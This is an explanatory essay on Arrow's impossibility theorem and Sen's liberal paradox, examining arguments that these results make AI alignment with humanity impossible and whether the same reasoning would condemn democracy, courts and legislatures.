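# Does the argument from Arrow's theorem against AI alignment also condemn democracy?

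## What does Arrow's theorem prove?

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a mathematical result about combining many people's rankings of options into one group ranking. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from it that humanity has no coherent set of values, and therefore that no AI could serve humanity as a whole. Democracies also have to turn many people's conflicting preferences into decisions, so the argument, if sound, may condemn them too.

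Recent papers use versions of the argument. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) bases its description of humanity as "a system of competing goals without a coherent global objective" on the theorem, though it also holds that human welfare can still rise over time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues against a single target for AI, relying partly on a 2018 paper by Eckersley, who used impossibility results of this kind to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Whether the theorem can support such broad claims depends on exactly what it proves.

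Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, found the result while he was still a graduate student. He published it in 1950 in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* and expanded it into a book the next year. It set the agenda for social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and Arrow received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1972. The 1950 paper starts with the two main ways capitalist democracies make social choices, voting and the market. Arrow asked whether either could be as consistent as economists expect one rational person to be. His first example was a voting puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet had described in 1785.

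### The majority cycle

An example with unequal blocs shows the puzzle well. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, imagined people who compare the outputs of an AI system as part of its training, and who fall into three camps. With the outputs relabelled A, B and C, their rankings are:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 45% | B | C | A |
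| 25% | C | A | B |

The options could equally be three candidates or three budgets. When they are compared two at a time, A beats B by 55 to 45, because the first and third blocs prefer A. B beats C by 75 to 25, because the first and second blocs prefer B. But the second and third blocs prefer C to A, so C beats A by 70 to 30, even though A beats B and B beats C.

This is a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle. Each person has a consistent ranking, yet no option is best by majority vote, because each loses to one of the others. Two of the three margins are very large, so the cycle doesn't come from a near-tie.

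A natural reaction is to blame pairwise majority voting and look for a better method. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda did this, as did Charles Dodgson and Duncan Black later, by studying how particular procedures behave. Arrow instead listed properties that any acceptable procedure should have and asked which procedures have them all.

### The conditions

The theorem concerns a fixed set of options and a fixed, finite number of people. Each person has a ranking that is complete (of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, finds x at least as good as z). Because ties are allowed, three options permit 13 different rankings, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations of rankings, which social choice theorists call profiles. A rule, in Arrow's sense, takes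 a profile and returns the group's comparison of the options.

Arrow called his conditions value judgments and did not claim that they were self-evident. His 1950 list differs slightly from the standard one today, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out as five requirements.

Unrestricted domain means that the rule must work for every possible profile. Arrow required this because a society that picks its rule before it knows what its members will want has to be ready for anything they might want. The condition concerns variety in people's preferences over a given set of options, and it would make sense even with only two options.

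Second, the rule must always return a social ordering, which is a complete and transitive ranking for the whole group. The ranking may contain ties but not cycles. This requirement and unrestricted domain are together enough to exclude pairwise majority voting when there are at least three people and three options.

Weak Pareto requires that if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ordering must put x above y. In 1950, Arrow derived this from two other conditions, that a rule should never lower an option in the social ordering because people rank it higher, and that it should not fix any result in advance.

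Non-dictatorship forbids a rule under which one person's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else prefers. This is a weak condition. As *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2013) stresses, the theorem does not require a rule to treat voters or candidates equally, so a rule that gives some people ten votes and others one can still satisfy the condition.

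The remaining condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), states that the social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Borda's method, in which voters award points by position, violates it. Suppose there are four options, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last. One voter has the ranking A, B, C, D and two have B, A, C, D. Then B gets 11 points and A gets 10. Now the first voter moves B from second place to last. B drops to 9 points and A keeps its 10, so the group now ranks A above B. All three voters still rank A and B as they did before, and the first voter has only changed how B ranks against C and D.

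Arrow defended IIA with the case of a candidate who dies after the voters have submitted their rankings. He thought the choice among the survivors should not depend on where voters had ranked the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the case fits, because the set of candidates shrinks while everyone's preferences stay the same, whereas IIA compares two different sets of preferences over the same candidates. IIA also limits only which preferences may count, so a rule that satisfies it can still consider other facts about the options, such as who would be poor under each.

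Arrow's theorem proves that, with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five requirements, so any rule that satisfies the first three and IIA has a dictator. With two options and an odd number of voters, a simple majority vote satisfies all five, so the theorem is not an objection to a single yes-or-no referendum considered by itself.

### How the proof works

The usual proofs, including the one in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), use decisive groups. A group is decisive for x over y if the social ordering puts x above y whenever all the group's members do. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive on every pair. The proof first shows that a group decisive on one pair is decisive on all pairs, and then that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group.

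Suppose a group gets its way on x over y even when everyone outside it prefers y to x. Suppose also that every member prefers x to a third option z, while the outsiders rank x and z in any way. Under IIA, the position of y doesn't affect how society ranks x and z, so we can place y between x and z in the members' rankings and above both in the outsiders' rankings. Society then ranks x above y because the group gets its way on that pair, and y above z by weak Pareto because everyone prefers y to z. By transitivity, society must rank x above z. The group's power on x over y therefore also gives it power on x over z, whatever the outsiders prefer. Similar arguments extend its power to every other pair.

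The shrinking step uses a profile with the same shape as the running example. Suppose a rule makes the 30 percent and 45 percent blocs decisive when they act together. Both prefer B to C, so society ranks B above C. The next step is to ask how society ranks A and C.

- If it puts A above C, the 30 percent bloc has prevailed against the other 70 percent, because nobody else has that preference. By IIA the bloc would prevail in every profile with the same split over A and C, and by the spreading step it is then decisive on everything.
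- If it does not put A above C, then C is at least level with A. B stands above C, so B must stand above A. Only the 45 percent bloc prefers B to A, and so that bloc is decisive on everything.

Either way, a smaller group now has all the power. We can then split that group in two, assign the same three rankings to its halves and the rest of the population, and repeat the argument. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle each of these invented profiles. Since the number of people is finite, the process ends with one person, who is a dictator. The three rankings form Condorcet's cycle, so the pattern that seemed to reveal a defect in one voting method also shows that no other method can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions.

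Piggins (2017) points out in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that the spreading step needs only strict social preferences to be transitive, while the shrinking step needs ties to be transitive as well. Relaxing the requirement for ties helps little, however. Allan Gibbard proved that every rule this makes available has an oligarchy, a set of people who decide whenever they agree and who each hold a veto when they do not.

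Arrow's theorem also depends on society being finite. In an infinite society, decisive groups can keep shrinking without ever reaching a single person, and Fishburn showed that non-dictatorial rules meeting Arrow's other conditions exist there. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) notes the obvious difficulty in applying this result to elections or hiring committees, which are finite. Humanity is finite too, so it cannot avoid the theorem this way.

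### Every rule fails somewhere

Arrow's theorem proves that for every rule satisfying weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship, there is some profile that the rule does not turn into an ordering. This is easy to confuse with the much stronger, and false, claim that there is a single profile which no such rule can turn into an ordering.

A second rule shows the difference. Under this rule, society ranks one option above another only if at least 80 percent of people do, and otherwise the two tie. The rule respects unanimity, compares two options at a time and has no dictator. In the running example the largest majority is 75 percent, so all three options tie, which is a valid but uninformative ordering. Now suppose that 60 percent of people rank the options A, B, C and 40 percent rank them C, A, B. Everyone prefers A to B, so the rule puts A above B. But B ties with C, and C ties with A, because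 both comparisons split 60 to 40. Those two ties imply that A and B should tie as well, which contradicts the first result. Simple majority voting orders this second population A, B, C, so each rule fails on a population that the other can order.

Majority voting also produces a consistent ranking in most small variations of the running example. If the 25 percent bloc changes its ranking from C, A, B to C, B, A, then B beats A by 70 to 30, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C still beats A by 70 to 30. The majority ranking is then B, C, A, with no cycle. After describing the voting paradox and a similar flaw in a test that economists used to compare policies, Arrow added that "the paradox need not occur", and his theorem contains no estimate of how often it does.

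This matters for claims about what humanity values, because at any given time humanity has only one profile, the actual one. IIA constrains how a rule's results at different profiles relate to each other, so it doesn't constrain the result at a single profile. The economist Ian Little raised a similar objection in 1952. If people's tastes changed, he would expect a new social ordering, but he saw no reason why it should have to resemble the old one. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson likewise wanted an ordering for the preferences people actually have, which Arrow's theorem does not rule out.

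In 1976, Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng proved versions of the theorem that do apply to a single profile. They replace IIA with a neutrality condition, which requires that any two pairs of options showing the same pattern of preferences within one profile get the same social ranking. Suppose Peter and Paul each want only more money. Society would then have to judge a transfer from rich Peter to poor Paul and a transfer from poor Peter to rich Paul alike, because Paul favors both and Peter opposes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards neutrality as easy to set aside for this reason, and that seems right. Arrow still had a good reason to consider many profiles, since whoever designs a rule usually has to choose it before knowing what people want. But concluding that the actual human population has no social ordering requires a further premise,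 which Arrow's theorem does not supply.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rankings carry no information about strength of preference. In the running example, the 30 percent who put C last might regard it as a catastrophe or as very slightly worse than B, and any rule the theorem covers would give the same result in both cases. Arrow left this information out on purpose because he thought it was meaningless to compare one person's utility (a numerical measure of how much an option is worth to someone) with another's. He acknowledged how much the theorem depended on this, and began one restatement of it with "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between people.

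A group may also be able to choose without a full ordering. Committees mostly need a decision, not a ranking of every option they might have considered. Arrow first required an ordering because he modelled collective choice on the choice of a rational individual, and James Buchanan criticised him in 1954 for attributing a property of individuals to groups. Arrow later defended the requirement on the ground that an ordering makes the final choice independent of the path to it. This is a fair concern. If the population of the running example votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, it ends with C. If it votes on B against C and then on the winner against A, it ends with A. So a group can choose without an ordering, but the outcome may then depend on the sequence of votes.

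Finally, people's preferences may not vary as freely as unrestricted domain allows. Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always yields an ordering when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed along a line so that everyone likes them less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. With A, B and C in that order on the line, the altered population above has single-peaked preferences. The original one does not, because its 25 percent bloc prefers both ends to the middle. Arrow himself relaxed unrestricted domain in 1950, while keeping his other conditions and the ban on comparing utilities. He concluded that a social optimum requires people to hold social and ethical norms that are "sufficiently similar".

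## How is the theorem used to argue that AI cannot serve humanity?

A writer who wants to get from Arrow's theorem to a conclusion about AI has to add one claim about what serving humanity requires and another about where humanity's values come from. Written out in full, the impossibility argument is:

1. An AI can serve humanity only if one social ordering stands for humanity's values.
2. That ordering must come from individual people's rankings, by a rule that meets Arrow's conditions.
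3. No such rule exists.

So no AI can serve humanity.

The argument is valid, because premise 1 requires the ordering that premises 2 and 3 together rule out. Premise 3 is Arrow's theorem, at least where there are three or more options, so whether the argument is sound depends on the first two premises.

Premise 1 comes partly from engineering. An optimizer searches many options for the one that scores highest on a fixed objective, and those scores rank the options. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a formal definition by Worley, on which an AI is aligned with someone if it ranks options as that person does. For an AI to be aligned with humanity in this sense, humanity must have a ranking for it to match. Worley warned that "humanity may not have consistent preferences".

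Premise 2 reflects a worry about imposing values on people. If the ordering doesn't come from people's own rankings, somebody must have chosen it for them. Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that building AI on a single moral doctrine would force that doctrine on those who reject it and could end in domination. Arrow's conditions look like minimum standards for avoiding that.

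### Three strengths of conclusion

Writers who use the theorem draw conclusions of three different strengths, and it supports them very unevenly.

The mildest claim is that no uniquely correct rule exists for combining people's values. Arrow's theorem supports this, because every rule must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem doesn't establish which one to give up. But someone who accepts this can still think that several rules are good enough, and that an AI built on any of them would serve people well.

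A stronger conclusion, that no AI can satisfy everyone, is true but has little to do with Arrow's theorem. Suppose five people share an office and vote between two temperatures. Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions here, even though it may leave two people too cold, because none of the conditions requires satisfying everyone.

The strongest conclusion is that "humanity's values" refers to nothing, so an AI has nothing to align with. The impossibility argument depends on this conclusion because it requires that the ordering in premise 1 not exist. It is also the conclusion the theorem supports least, because Arrow's result leaves open whether the actual population has an ordering.

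### Mishra on RLHF

Mishra applied the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making a language model's answers more acceptable to people. Developers ask people, whom Mishra calls reinforcers, to compare outputs. They use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a single score, and then train the AI to produce outputs that score well. In Mishra's model, the developer has to merge the reinforcers' rankings of the outputs into a single ranking.

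Mishra acknowledges that he borrowed the mathematics. In this setting, the dictator of Arrow's theorem is one of the reinforcers. A common complaint about RLHF is that reinforcers don't resemble users, and Mishra says about half of OpenAI's were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. He sets that problem aside and argues that the theorem would apply even to a perfectly representative panel.

Mishra concludes that there is "no unique voting rule" for training an AI while treating every reinforcer equally. Equal treatment isn't really the obstacle, since majority voting and Borda's method both count every reinforcer the same. Majority voting fails on transitivity, and Borda's method fails on IIA. But Mishra is right that there is no unique rule, because rules that treat everyone equally can choose differently. In the running example, whose numbers are his, plurality voting picks B, which has 45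 percent of first places. A runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and C's supporters then move to A, which beats B by 55 to 45. Mishra's text swaps these two results, but this doesn't affect his point.

Two companies could therefore hire reinforcers with identical opinions and still end up with different models. Mishra wants developers either to agree on a common voting rule or to disclose their own in the model card, the document that describes a released model. This advice is sensible and requires only the mildest of the three conclusions.

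Developers may not think of themselves as holding a vote, but RLHF already contains a rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks outputs as Borda's method would. If reinforcers compare every pair equally often, an output's rank depends on its average share of wins. In the running example:

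| Output | Share of wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 30% against C | 42.5% |
| B | 45% against A, 75% against C | 60% |
| C | 70% against A, 25% against B | 47.5% |

The reward model ranks B first, then C, then A. This ordering is complete and transitive even though the population has a majority cycle. Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Borda's method violates IIA. B scores above A, although 55 percent of people prefer A to B, because B does much better than A against C.

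### Sen's theorem on rights

Mishra's larger claim, that universal alignment is impossible, rests on a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen was interested in choices that are nobody else's business. He thought, for example, that society should let someone who prefers pink walls to white ones have them, even if most people would prefer them white.

To make this precise, Sen gave people protected pairs of options. If x and y are a protected pair for someone who prefers x to y, then society must not choose y when x is available. Minimal liberalism is the condition that at least two people each have a protected pair. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy minimal liberalism and the Pareto condition for every possible profile and always leave something to choose. (The Pareto condition here forbids choosing an option if everyone prefers some other available option to it.)

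His example has a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, and would least like it to go unread.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Libertine reads it |
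| Libertine | Prude reads it | Libertine reads it | Nobody reads it |

The choice between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it belongs to the prude. He prefers that nobody read it, so society may not make him read it. The choice between the libertine reading it and nobody reading it belongs to the libertine. He prefers to read it, so society may not leave the book unread. The only remaining outcome is that the libertine reads it. But both would rather the prude read it than the libertine, so the Pareto condition excludes that outcome too, and society has no permissible choice.

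Sen's theorem does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives or a transitive social ranking. Mishra calls it stronger than Arrow's for that reason, but Sen's theorem also assumes a condition about rights that Arrow's does not, so neither theorem is a special case of the other.

In Mishra's example, a language model can describe a political party as fascist, as not fascist, or in neutral terms. One reinforcer ranks these neutral, fascist, not fascist, and the other ranks them not fascist, neutral, fascist. These rankings don't produce a contradiction, because answering "not fascist" respects both protected preferences and there is no answer that both reinforcers prefer to it. The contradiction appears if the second reinforcer's ranking is fascist, not fascist, neutral. This mistake doesn't affect Sen's theorem, but the example shows that two people can disagree sharply about an output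 without any conflict between their rights and the Pareto condition.

### Does "universal alignment is impossible" follow?

Mishra infers from Sen's theorem that any AI trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension", but the theorem doesn't establish this. It shows that each rule fails for at least one combination of individual preferences, but the rule could still succeed for most of them. It also doesn't show that every user loses something. In the example Mishra gives, the second reinforcer gets his favorite answer.

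The conflict in Sen's example also depends on each person caring about the other's reading. If the prude and the libertine each cared only about his own reading, both could be content with the libertine having the book. Mishra's practical case is a student who doesn't want to encounter language the student considers racist. A chatbot could avoid that language with this student and talk differently to others. Sen's theorem still holds, because the options can be redefined as complete arrangements of what the chatbot says to each person. But in cases like this, a conflict then requires people to have strong preferences about what the chatbot says to others in private. Some people do have such preferences, so the problem is real, but its size depends on how many people have them.

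Sen's theorem is a better objection to a more specific proposal. Reddy reports in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* that Korinek and Balwit suggest AI should rely on the values people share and respect fundamental rights where disagreement is irreconcilable. Reddy sets Mishra's argument against this proposal. In Sen's example, respecting both people's rights gives the book to the libertine, although both prefer another outcome. A designer who wants an AI to respect rights may sometimes have to accept such results.

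Arrow's theorem doesn't establish Mishra's conclusion either. It shows that no voting rule meets all the conditions, which makes universal alignment impossible only if universal alignment means meeting all of them for every possible profile of preferences. Under that definition the impossibility follows immediately, but we learn little from it about whether an AI could serve the people who actually exist.

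*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses a different definition and reaches a positive result. It considers an AI that offers each user k answers to choose from. For a broad class of preferences, including cyclic ones, the answers can be chosen, possibly at random, so that whatever single answer a rival offers, on average at least k/(k+1) of people will find one of the k answers at least as good. The guaranteed share is one half with one answer and two thirds with two, and it approaches 100% as k grows.

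The running example shows why this helps. Suppose the AI offers both B and C. The only possible complaint is that A is missing, but 70 percent of people prefer something on offer to A, since the 45 percent bloc prefers B and the 25 percent bloc prefers C. If the AI offers all three, everyone gets their favorite, and the majority cycle no longer matters. The method works only where different people can take different answers, so it would not help an AI that had to choose one climate policy or one set of laws for everybody.

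Mishra also recommends aligning AI narrowly, with a family of models for particular tasks and groups. The theorems support this less than he suggests, because both apply to any group of two or more people. Narrow alignment may still be easier, because members of a small group may agree more, but that does not follow from either theorem.

### Other uses of the argument

Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, draws a milder conclusion than the other writers who use these results, that no rule for combining people's views is uniquely correct. He accepts the impossibility theorems and infers that social choice processes "seem unable to settle deeper questions about standing, measurement, and aggregation", meaning whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. He looks for principles that people with different moralities could all regard as fair, rather than concluding that alignment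 is impossible. People might regard principles as fair because they already share them (as many do human rights), because they would choose them without knowing their own place in society, or because they have debated and voted on them. He concedes that choosing a voting procedure may bring the paradoxes back, and he follows Sen in doubting that anyone will find a perfect system.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a similar "fair process" view, that people need to agree on a procedure they consider legitimate but not on values. This view drops premise 1. According to the paper, other sources of misalignment would remain even if people agreed on a procedure.

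Much of the recent technical work is similarly cautious. Two papers from 2026 discuss the impossibility theorems without treating them as a reason to give up. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) surveys research that treats reward modeling as preference aggregation whenever annotators truly disagree. Researchers in this field use conditions like Arrow's to find where a training method fails, and then look for one that fails less badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the classical results are hard to apply directly, because developers choose among settings of a model's many parameters, not among a few separate options. Its main theorem shows that if people's preferences have a suitable linear form, finding the model that maximizes social welfare is a linear optimization problem.

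In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked whose values count. One of his examples is a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot can't please all of them all the time, and he thought the same would be true of platoons, companies and nations. He first wrote that alignment with humans in general "would seem impossible", and later summarized the claim as "very hard". His argument is a version of the claim that no AI can satisfy everyone. Miller drew on biology and game theory and did not cite Arrow, whose theorem he didn't need because conflicting interests are enough to establish that claim.

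One commenter replied that some changes to the world, such as curing cancer, would please almost everyone. Miller agreed in principle but doubted that people would agree in practice, noting that they can't even agree to fund much longevity research. Another commenter suggested that alignment only has to exclude horrible results such as human extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly suggests that misalignment may be a clearer idea than alignment, because people agree much more about which outcomes are terrible. Miller pointed out that some antinatalists and ecological extremists want humanity to die out. This shows that not everyone rejects even the worst outcomes, but it does little to refute the claim that nearly everyone does.

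Two papers from 2026 make the claim about satisfying everyone more forcefully. *Mission Impossible*, a conference paper, argues that when groups make coherent but conflicting moral judgments about the same actions, no single policy can satisfy all of them, apart from degenerate cases. It adds that with stronger disagreement, aggregation can produce a policy that is misaligned with every group. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* cites Mishra as saying that RLHF "must necessarily override personal preferences". That wording is stronger than Sen's theorem permits. The theorem shows that a rule that always respects the Pareto condition cannot guarantee two people's protected preferences in every possible case, but it doesn't show that the rule will override any of them in an actual case.

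Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, used Arrow's theorem in a much more ambitious argument. He collected impossibility results and other limits from 13 fields, including control theory, economics and astronomy, as evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Solving the control problem, he wrote, would imply "that multiple established results are wrong". He reasoned that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another problem known to be unsolvable. This is correct, but he didn't show that controlling an AI requires a voting rule that meets Arrow's conditions. He defined the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", which is not obviously a question about ranking options.

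Yampolskiy also quotes his account of Arrow's theorem from Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), which was written in 2018. Eckersley attributes such results to competing objectives, such as maximizing total wellbeing and avoiding suffering. His subtitle advises designers not to give an AI with general intelligence a utility function, which is very different from claiming that nobody can control such an AI. A later survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), is more careful. It lists Arrow's theorem as proven and classifies it as a tradeoff, where "you can't have it all". The same table lists the uncontrollability of AI as less than rigorously proven, and only "under degenerate conditions".

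*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses Arrow's theorem against one method of alignment, learning people's preferences from observation and then aggregating them. It recommends starting instead from principles that already have broad support. It also mentions a common way around the theorem, settling for the Pareto front, which is the set of options that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. This doesn't always help much. In the running example, A, B and C are all on the Pareto front, so the AI would still have to choose among them.

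*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* draws the strongest conclusion. It claims Arrow showed that there is "no logically coherent way to define the best interest of society" that is also fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. *The Specification Trap* (2025) reaches a similar position without Arrow, relying instead on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts everything on a single scale, so if Berlin was right, no utility function can represent human values completely. This argument is separate from the one in the numbered premises, because the conflict Berlin described can arise within one person and would remain even if everyone had the same values.

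## What does it mean to reply that the argument proves too much?

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning, applied to a different case, leads to a conclusion that is plainly false. To test the impossibility argument this way, replace "AI" with "government" and "humanity" with "a people":

1. A government can serve a people only if one social ordering stands for that people's values.
2. That ordering must come from individual people's rankings, by a rule that meets Arrow's conditions.
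3. No such rule exists.

So no government can serve its people.

The argument gives a similar result for a market, a hiring committee or the board of a charity. It is hard to believe that no government can serve its people. Some governments provide clean water and pay pensions on time, while others rob their people, and the claim cannot account for that difference.

A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise. Premise 3 is a theorem, so premise 1 or premise 2 must be false. The reply doesn't establish which, and premise 2 is broad because it includes all of Arrow's conditions.

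People who think the argument fails against democracy disagree about where it fails. Mackie, a political theorist, sorted the replies to critics who use social choice theory against democracy. Pluralists think that frequent majority cycles are good for democracy, which amounts to rejecting premise 1. Epistemic democrats regard voting as a way to approximate a standard of justice that doesn't depend on the vote, so they would reject premise 2. Deliberative democrats expect discussion to reduce the problem, presumably by making some combinations of preferences less likely. Another group considers social choice theory irrelevant to democracy. Mackie thinks none of these replies is sufficient.

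The reply also has a gap, because premise 1 of the original argument is about AI and premise 1 of the new one is about governments. Someone could consistently accept the first and deny the second. The reply works against anyone who bases both premises on a general claim, such as that nothing can serve a group unless a single social ordering represents the group's values. If governments are a counterexample to that claim, it can no longer support the premise about AI, though some fact specific to AI still might.

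### What a defender can answer

A defender of the impossibility argument could accept the conclusion about democracy. The political scientist William Riker came close to this view. As Ingham (2013) explains, he thought phrases like "the will of the majority" often refer to nothing. This position is consistent, but it makes the argument much less useful as a warning about AI. If governments can't serve people either, the fact that an AI can't is no reason to leave a decision with a government. We would need some other standard to compare them.

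Another answer is that AI differs from human institutions in a way that matters. An optimizer needs a score for every option it considers, whereas a parliament can pass one law at a time without ranking all the laws it might have passed. An AI might also do more damage with inconsistent goals, or be harder to correct. But a difference rescues the argument as it stands only if it explains why premises 1 and 2 are both true of AI when at least one of them is false of governments, and greater speed or power doesn't explain that by itself.

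The defender could also weaken the conclusion to what Arrow's theorem does establish, that no AI can follow a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions for every possible profile. The same is true of every government. But an AI with this limitation could still serve people as well as a good government does, or better. A defender who makes only the weaker claim therefore can't conclude that alignment with humanity is impossible.

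The force of this reply depends largely on what "serve" means, and the impossibility argument must use the word in the same sense throughout. If serving people means satisfying a perfect social ordering, then no government serves its people, and the substitution hasn't produced a false conclusion. If it means doing reasonably well by them, the conclusion about governments is false, but premise 1 also looks much less plausible, because it is unclear why doing reasonably well would require a complete ranking.

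### Following the values people share

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, reject the pessimistic conclusion about AI drawn from Arrow's theorem. They distinguish direct alignment, where an AI pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, where it pursues the goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, the operator of a social network wants a system that keeps users engaged. The system does this but also makes politics more polarized, and the operator keeps using it anyway. Since the system does what the operator wants, the failure is one of social alignment.

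In the ideal case, society would have a complete ordering of the options and would run the AI itself. Korinek and Balwit accept that Arrow's theorem generally rules out such an ordering, but they add that this "does not imply that we need to give up on social alignment entirely".

Korinek and Balwit instead propose a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. An AI is socially aligned if its choices follow the rankings society agrees on, and it violates social alignment if its choices go against them. Korinek and Balwit count near-universal agreement as sufficient, and they expect it to cover, for example, saving lives and not actively discriminating against minorities.

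Reddy takes the paper to mean that AI should fall back on fundamental rights wherever people disagree. But the paper describes rights as "a common mechanism by which society represents partial social preferences", with examples including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's data protection law. On this account, rights are part of what people already agree on. Where people don't agree, Korinek and Balwit think society may at least agree to leave AI systems and their operators free to choose, as it does with the design of a new product. In other cases any choice will be contentious, and they leave governance to settle the conflict.

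This affects the objection that Reddy took from Sen's theorem, because rights that aren't a general fallback don't have to settle every disagreement. But Sen's conflict can still arise over the rights that people agree on.

Korinek and Balwit reject premise 1 directly by describing a kind of alignment that doesn't need a complete social ordering, rather than arguing from the success of democracy. This goes further than the proves-too-much reply.

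However, their standard may require very little of an AI. In the running example of a majority cycle, people don't unanimously prefer any output to another, so requiring unanimity gives the AI no guidance. If 75 percent agreement is enough, the AI learns only that B is better than C, and may choose either A or B. Lowering the threshold to 55 percent brings back the cycle. Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less, so humanity as a whole would give an AI fewer instructions than a town would.

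Korinek and Balwit also warn that someone who perfectly carried out society's preferences through an AI would become a dictator if those preferences changed, or if he had misjudged them. They consider this a significant risk when no democratic process exists to correct him.

### Courts and legislatures

American lawyers have argued about Arrow's theorem since at least the early 1980s. Easterbrook's *Ways of Criticizing the Court* (1982) used it to defend the US Supreme Court against the complaint that its decisions contradicted each other.

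Easterbrook imagined nine Justices who disagree about the Constitution's ban on laws "respecting an establishment of religion". Three would forbid all public aid to religion, three would allow aid that treats religious and nonreligious groups alike, and three would weigh the purpose and effects of each law. He gave the groups rankings that form a majority cycle, so whichever rule the Court adopts, six Justices prefer one of the others. Following precedent would stop the cycle, but the surviving rule would then depend on which two rules the lawyers happened to argue about in the first case.

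One of his real examples is a case from 1949, *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer*. Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts hear suits between citizens of different states. The Court had to decide whether a federal court could also hear a suit between a resident of the District of Columbia, which isn't a state, and a citizen of a state. The Justices divided as follows:

| Justices | Does the District count as a state here? | Can Congress give these courts cases outside Article III? | Can the court hear the suit? |
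|---|---|---|---|
| Three | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | Yes |
| Four | No | No | No |
| Majority | No (7–2) | No (6–3) | Yes (5–4) |

Each Justice's answers are consistent, but the answers that won a majority contradict each other. If the District doesn't count as a state and Congress can't add to Article III, the court has no power to hear the suit, yet five Justices voted that it does.

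The Justices in *Tidewater* answered yes-or-no questions instead of ranking options, so the case isn't strictly an instance of Arrow's theorem. List (2011), in *The Logical Space of Democracy*, proved a related result: for all but the simplest decisions, a procedure can meet at most two of three requirements, which are that it be robust to pluralism, that it respect majorities in a basic sense, and that its collective judgments be rational. In *Tidewater* the Court followed the majority on each question and ended up with an inconsistent set of answers. List's result, like the proves-too-much reply, leaves open which requirement to give up.

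Easterbrook argued that the Court should meet all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, so a general demand for consistency "asks the impossible of the Court". He concluded that the Court's critics were applying a standard that no such body could meet, and that they should argue instead about whether particular decisions were right. He did not conclude that the Court was incapable of doing its job. He still thought inconsistency was harmful, because a large stock of conflicting precedents lets Justices justify almost anything, and he expected the Court to claim more power over the other branches as a result.

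Other writers have used social choice theory against one institution while favoring another. Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* discusses an article in which Riker and Barry Weingast argued that the instability of majority voting in legislatures supports stricter review by courts. It replies that a vote's stability has little to do with whether the resulting law is constitutional.

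Jeremy Waldron raises a more basic difficulty in *Five to Four*. Appellate courts also decide by majority vote, so if Arrow's theorem makes legislatures incoherent, it may make courts incoherent too. This is the most effective form of the proves-too-much reply, because the theorem applies to the courts that critics prefer as well as to the legislatures they attack. Easterbrook had made a related point in a footnote, writing that problems in combining preferences are no more a reason to give judges extra power to override legislatures than to give it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers.

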